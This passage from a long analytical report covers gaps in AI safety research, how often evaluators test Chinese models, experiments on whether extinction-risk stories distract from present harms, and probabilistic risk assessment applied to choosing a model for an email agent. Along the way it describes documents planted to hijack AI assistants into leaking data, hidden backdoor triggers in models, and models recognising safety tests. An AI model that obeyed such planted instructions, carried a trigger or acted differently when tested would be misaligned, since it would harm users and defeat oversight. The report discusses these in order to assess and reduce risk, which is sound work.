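Together these areas made up 6% of all the universities' papers on generative AI and 4% of the companies'. Most of those papers had nothing to do with risk, and safety and reliability papers of every kind made up only 12% of the universities' total and 16% of the companies'. Many papers that matched a search word weren't about safety, including all but about 16 of the 62 papers on medicine. None of the papers on persuasion and similar behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or attachment to them, although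 families had already sued Character.ai over teenagers who harmed themselves after forming such attachments.

A keyword search will miss some relevant papers. Its medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", for example, so it could overlook an abstract that mentioned only patients. Eleven institutions are also a narrow sample, since specialists in medicine or finance elsewhere may study these risks. The gap in research by the leading AI companies is more convincing, because those companies know the most about how people use their products.

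Strauss and colleagues give three reasons for the gaps. Outside researchers lack data because the companies keep records of conversations and failures private. The companies have little reason to publish bad news about their own products, since doing so could help someone sue them. The ideas behind alignment research came from people worried about human extinction, who saw the model itself as the source of danger and paid less attention to the business around it.

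The third reason is harder to test. It could be true even though few papers are about catastrophes, because researchers can apply methods from people who feared extinction to ordinary faults. But interpretability and alignment training also make products more reliable, so a company with no interest in extinction would pay for much of the same work. The studies count papers, not grants, so they can't show how much funders' interests determined the topics.

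Publication counts also miss research that companies don't publish. Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues think the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons. The companies still strongly influence what others study. They wrote fewer than half as many papers as the universities but received about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the universities.

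Researchers need enough time with a model as well as permission to use it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), no outside tester had more than three weeks of continuous access to OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. The testers, who included government institutes, could use versions that had no safety filters or had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, which are unavailable to academics who study the public version.

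### Why forecasters underrated Chinese AI

Governments reacted strongly to the Chinese origin of DeepSeek's models, but many people in AI safety had earlier made the opposite mistake of paying Chinese developers too little attention. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, collects their failed predictions. For example, the AI safety entrepreneur Connor Leahy said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". According to the essay, the community was confidently wrong in one direction and then failed to admit it.

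The salience hypothesis could explain this. Few people in the West had heard of DeepSeek before it released V3 in December 2024, and people are unlikely to worry about a company they haven't heard of. Commenters on the essay had other explanations. One was that little AI research had come out of China until a few years earlier. Another was that China lacked computing power, which was true and a good reason to expect slower progress. Leahy replied that only American companies had been driving the race when he spoke, and that others had joined in the two years since.

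Some of the predictions were also less wrong than the essay suggests. Eight weeks before R1 came out, Larks (2024), in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, reposted an argument by the writer Gwern that presented China as a follower. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, later found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best models of late 2024, so DeepSeek was following, but closely enough to matter. The essay's writer also went looking for bad predictions, so the essay can't show how common the mistake was. Showing that would require a base rate, such as the share of all 2023 forecasts about Chinese AI that turned out too low.

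### How often evaluators test Chinese models

By November 2026, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* listed 15 evaluation reports, three of them on Chinese models. METR published these three between February and June 2025, starting about three weeks after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous. Since then, it has published four reports on American models and none on Chinese ones, although Chinese models have improved a great deal.

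Access explains this pattern better than nationality does. All 12 reports on American models cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic and describe partnerships with the developer. The list includes no reports on models from Google, Meta or xAI, so those American companies received less of this attention than DeepSeek did. METR tested the Chinese models without their developers' involvement. Evaluators looking for new dangers also have good reason to start with the most capable models, which have mostly been American.

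Other evaluators have concentrated on Chinese models. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking even though its first-month downloads were only a tenth of R1's. In China, the research institute CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT published most of the results without naming the models, so those results are little help to anyone choosing a model.

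Independent tests of Chinese models still seem to be scarce. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* says that few laboratories test them systematically, because evaluators built most of their tools around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It describes Neo Research, in Singapore, as one of the few. The article also shows how a national label can attract attention. Its headline is about Chinese models, but Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus recognised tests most often, at nearly 80%, compared with 60% for the highest-scoring Chinese model.

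Chinese and Western researchers largely agree on which dangers to look for. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested about 20 models from both countries for risks such as hacking, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 422* that these risks overlap almost completely with those American developers test for. He finds this reassuring, and it may mean that experts in different political systems independently reached the same view of the hazards. But the Shanghai team borrowed methods, including an experimental set-up from Anthropic and Redwood Research, and researchers who share tests will tend to study the same risks.

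### Whether one risk crowds out others

Critics of research on extinction risk from AI often say it distracts from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses a well-known example, a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The criticism assumes that attention to one risk takes attention away from another.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments took place in the United States, except for half of the second, which took place in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then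 rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings relative to the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
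| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, in Study 1, about present harms too. These were the only effects in the table that remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. People in all groups thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

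Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 points towards distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Study 3 did not reproduce it. Study 3's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. Study 3 was also larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one from each category.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, takes the experiments as support for a general rule that AI worries add to one another. They are evidence against the idea that a vivid risk pushes others out of people's minds. But participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a funder can't spend the same money on two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions'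 agendas, funding and regulation. Reading five headlines once is also very different from working for years among people who talk mainly about extinction.

In Silva and Oduro's sample, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, but their number grew from 318 to 1,213. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period, so safety researchers could publish more without displacing work on discrimination.

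At AI companies, however, concern about catastrophe may have displaced work on bias. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' attention to bias had waned while their work on alignment and testing grew, though commercial priorities could have caused both changes. Most of the companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a dangerous capability requires new safeguards, also concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions that cover discrimination, from NVIDIA and Cohere. Showing that displacement occurred would require comparing the companies' budgets and staffing before and after they adopted these frameworks.

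## The same decisions under a systematic risk assessment

In most of the cases so far, officials, companies and researchers acted on some AI risks without using the same method to estimate the alternatives. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can make such comparisons with probabilistic risk assessment. They break a possible accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale assessment of this kind, which covered catastrophic reactor failures.

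*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to general-purpose AI and provides a workbook for it. Engineers know how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, but nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, so the method had to change.

### From a list of hazards to a risk level

An assessment runs roughly as follows.

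1. Set the scope. Assessors record the version of the system, the access they have to it, the safeguards they assume and the period their estimates cover, such as one year.
2. List the hazards. A taxonomy directs assessors to the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and connections it can use, and the parts of society it could harm. Under each heading they look for harm from a system that does something dangerous well and from one that does something useful badly.
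3. Trace paths to harm. Assessors work forwards from a hazard and backwards from a possible disaster. In one path, an attacker plants a document in the files an AI assistant searches. The assistant finds it during a routine task, and hidden instructions make the assistant forward confidential data.
4. Estimate the severity. There are six levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion.
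5. Estimate the likelihood. Assessors choose a band, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, because an exact figure for an unprecedented event would be spurious.
6. Record the uncertainty. For each path, assessors write down their evidence and assumptions, and how much the estimate would change if an important assumption were wrong.

The workbook converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. It reports the highest level in each group of hazards, since an average could hide one severe risk among many mild ones. Team members estimate separately, compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and then use the highest remaining estimate.

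To estimate likelihood, assessors multiply the probabilities of the steps. For deliberate misuse, a simple version is:

probability of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it if it exists × chance that harm follows if they do

Multiplying invented chances of 50%, 10% and 4% gives 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Test results can replace some of the guesses. If testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time, assessors can use that figure as evidence for one step, after asking how closely the test resembled real use.

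In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues think this approach can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, so they choose a smaller set based on attacker, target and means of attack. For each scenario, they estimate the harm without AI and then how much AI adds. Experts give a most likely value and a range for every quantity, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to show how widely the total could vary.

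### Risk lists and incident reports as inputs

The MIT AI Risk Repository can help assessors list hazards. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it has grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and that most of the risks fit into 24 types. The project's website also links the risks to recorded incidents and laws. The list can remind assessors of a hazard they had forgotten, but they still need evidence of how often it causes harm.

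Incident reports could supply some of that evidence. Today's databases depend on what journalists choose to cover, whereas a legal duty to report would apply to famous and obscure companies alike. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Mandatory reporting in those industries generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries.

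Reporting near misses is usually voluntary, although they are far more common than harmful incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm. If a hijacked AI agent drafts an email containing a password and an employee deletes the draft before it is sent, nobody is hurt, but the event is still evidence of how often hijacking works.

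The definition of a reportable incident matters. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report thefts of that data even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

People also report less when they expect punishment. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has received over two million reports, partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. Its similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI developers, who compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. They suggest separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding developers responsible.

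By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting requirements for general-purpose AI. New York's RAISE Act now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A small firm's losses from a hijacked email agent would probably not count as critical. Even complete reports would give only the number of failures. To calculate failure rates, assessors would also need to know how often people used each system, just as they need mileage for driverless cars.

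### Choosing a model for an email agent

Suppose a firm wants an agent that reads incoming email and sends replies. It can run a Chinese open-weight model on rented servers or pay for an American model hosted by its developer. The lowest severity level starts at $10 million, far above the likely losses, so this example follows the same steps but estimates losses in dollars and adds them up. All its figures are invented.

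The firm lists three hazards. An outsider could hijack the agent. Data could leak from the vendor, which is the developer for the American model and the company renting out the servers for the Chinese one. Or someone could have trained the model to misbehave on a hidden trigger. For hijacking, the calculation is:

expected yearly loss = malicious emails per year × share that hijack the agent × average loss per hijacking

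If the firm receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and loses an average of $2,000 per successful attack, its expected annual loss is $60,000 with the Chinese model, at a 3% success rate, and $10,000 with the American one, at 0.5%. The firm can get the success rates from tests like CAISI's and the number of attacks from its own mail filter.

| Expected loss per year (invented) | Self-hosted Chinese model | Hosted American model |
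|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Data exposure at the vendor | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Hidden trigger | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $85,000 | $62,000 |
| Total if an employee approves every outgoing email | $31,000 | $53,000 |
| Total with approval, if the trigger is ten times as likely in the Chinese model as first assumed | $211,000 | $53,000 |

The American model is ahead at first because it is harder to hijack. But if an employee must approve every outgoing email and this prevents 90% of the hijacking losses, the firm saves $54,000 a year with the Chinese model and only $9,000 with the American one, which puts the Chinese model ahead. A buyer who looked only at the hijacking tests would miss this, because the better model depends on how the firm uses it.

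Approval also takes staff time, which the table doesn't include. If that time costs more than $9,000 a year, the firm would do better to use the American model without approval, at $62,000. The Chinese model with approval is then cheaper only if the staff time costs less than $31,000 a year.

The last row reverses the order again, though a much smaller change would be enough to do so. With approval in place for both models, the Chinese model stays ahead only while its expected loss from a trigger is below $42,000, about twice the assumed figure. If a trigger going off would cost the firm $2 million, the choice depends on whether the yearly chance of that is 1% or slightly over 2%, and no available test can tell these apart. The firm now knows which number decides the choice but can't get it from the assessment. The case for rules based on a model's origin depends on the same unknown number.

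The firm can still make the unknown matter less, for example by stopping the agent from writing to addresses outside an approved list. That would limit what a trigger could do in either model. If such limits prevented 80% of the trigger losses, each model would cost about $51,000 a year even in the tenfold case.

### Guesses, false precision and missing hazards

Wisakanto and colleagues admit that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective and that another team might not reproduce them. A survey illustrates how much estimates can differ. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds. The experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a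 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Estimates from forecasting tournaments were far lower, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they were for a catastrophe defined as 800 million deaths. Part of the gap therefore comes from the definition. Part may also come from who gave the estimates, since specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. An assessor who used either group's estimate would also be adopting that group's outlook.

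Such figures are also easy to combine wrongly. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the risks probably depend on one another and the experts never estimated the combined chance. If each risk had a 10% chance, that calculation would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models assume independence without good reason. Checking the assumption is laborious, because a model with five quantities has 10 pairs that could be related and one with ten has 45. The email example rests on the same assumption. An employee who approves outgoing mail might also catch some of the damage from a hidden trigger, but the table leaves out that benefit.

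*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system may look low-risk when the probability of harm is measured per interaction and high-risk when it is measured per year. If each email has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious leak, an agent that handles 500,000 emails a year has about a 39% chance of causing at least one leak in that year.

Broad bands make the uncertainty visible but don't remove it. If an assessor can place each of three steps only within a factor of ten, the product could vary by a factor of a thousand. Band definitions can also contain errors. For most severity levels, Wisakanto and colleagues' table equates a death with about $10 million, but its fourth level starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion. At the same rate, 40,000 deaths would equal $400 billion. The $40 billion figure looks like a misprint, and it would make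 a $100 billion loss count as "devastating" instead of "severe".

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting each estimate with the strength of the knowledge behind it. In the email example, the firm would note that the hijacking figures come from tests and the trigger figures are guesses. A manager who saw only the totals could easily assume that $31,000 and $53,000 were equally well supported.

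Risk totals leave out any hazard that nobody lists, so Jackson and colleagues suggest treating many current estimates as lower bounds. The email example omits the sudden loss of service, which happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026 when they lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. If such a loss would cost the firm more than $23,000 a year on average, the Chinese model would be ahead even without human approval. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1984 assessment of ethylene dibromide similarly left out gasoline fumes.

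### Vivid cases, incentives and cost

Assessors are still prone to the availability heuristic. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure and too little to common but less salient risks. In a possible example from the survey by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity, and the researchers suggest that salience may be one reason. However, every expert could name top concerns, while only those with relevant knowledge rated the severity of each risk, so the two rankings come partly from different people.

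People inside companies are often under pressure to underestimate risk, because a high rating can delay a product. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose replacing overall scores for likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors. Assessors would check whether anyone has tested the system for bias, how diverse the affected people are and how often similar incidents have happened, rather than estimate how likely a biased decision is. A convenient guess is then harder to hide, because a colleague can look up the answers. But someone must still decide how much each factor counts. Murphy and Matthews also support their argument with notorious failures, such as Zillow's losses on homes, which cannot show how often ordinary risk assessments work.

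A thorough assessment is slow and expensive. Wisakanto and colleagues offer shallower versions but accept that the cost can be prohibitive for urgent decisions or small organisations. If the email firm spent $100,000 on an assessment to choose between options that differ by $22,000 a year, it would need more than four years to recover the money, even if the assessment stopped it from choosing wrongly. The US Navy restricted DeepSeek's models four days after the release of R1, too soon for a full assessment. The developer may also replace the model before an assessment is finished.

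Some researchers hope to save time by having language models simulate the experts. Jackson and colleagues report promising agreement with human estimates, but nobody has shown that the models' estimates are accurate. Relying on AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is also circular.

### Whether structure improves agreement or accuracy

Two security studies measured how far assessors agree when they use the same scoring rules. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examined a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people answered detailed questions about threats, and the researchers calculated a severity band from each person's answers. Any two raters' answers produced the same band 92% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance, and raters will often agree by luck if most threats belong in one band.

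In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 cases. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one point in 96.7%. Two people picking scores at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. Most disagreements arose where documents described a control but nothing in the software showed that anyone enforced it, so better evidence would probably have helped more than a more detailed scale.

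Both results describe people who used scoring rules, so the results can't show how much the rules improved agreement. People can also agree and be wrong. If eight assessors all rely on a rubric that omits hidden triggers, they will all miss those triggers.

There is less evidence about accuracy. Murphy and Matthews cite a 2014 study by Mellers and co-authors for the claim that people judge probabilities better when they break a question into parts. Nobody can yet check this for AI catastrophes because, as Jackson and colleagues note, the disasters AI risk models describe have not happened. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, and the email firm could compare its forecast of hijackings with the number it detects over a year.

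An advantage of numerical forecasts is that they can be clearly shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and the damage hardly changes, reviewers know the model needs correcting. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models on different assumptions. If the models give different loss estimates but the same safeguard prevents the most harm in each, a decision-maker can still choose that safeguard.

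### Using salience to decide what to examine first

Nobody can assess every AI system in depth, so assessors have to choose where to start. Salience has a role here even in the systematic method of Wisakanto and colleagues, where assessors can use prominent threats and comparable cases as a rough guide to which paths to analyze first.

Officials have good reasons to let headlines influence what they test first. Headlines are easy to collect, and they sometimes track how many people use a system, as when DeepSeek's downloads and press coverage rose in the same week. A surprising incident can also reveal a fault that many systems share, as when one Waymo in Atlanta passed a stopped school bus. Mistakes about what to test also do less harm than mistakes about what to ban. If officials test a famous model first and find nothing wrong, they lose a few weeks of work, whereas if they ban it without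 testing, its users lose the product for as long as the ban lasts.

This argument supports testing famous systems first, but an agency should still require the same evidence before restricting them as it would for any other system. It also has to keep some capacity for testing systems that nobody is talking about. Otherwise it will find faults mainly in famous systems, and those findings will seem to confirm that it was right to look there. It might never test a system whose errors are hard to notice, like the hospital sepsis model.

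An agency could check whether news coverage helps it find faulty systems. Suppose it tests 20 systems a year, choosing 15 because of news coverage and five by lottery from all those in wide use. If 40% of the systems from the news and 20% of those from the lottery had serious faults, the coverage would be a useful guide. If the two shares were about equal, the agency could ignore coverage when choosing what to test. With only five lottery tests a year, it would need several years to tell which was true, but those tests would also help it estimate how common serious faults are among systems in wide use.
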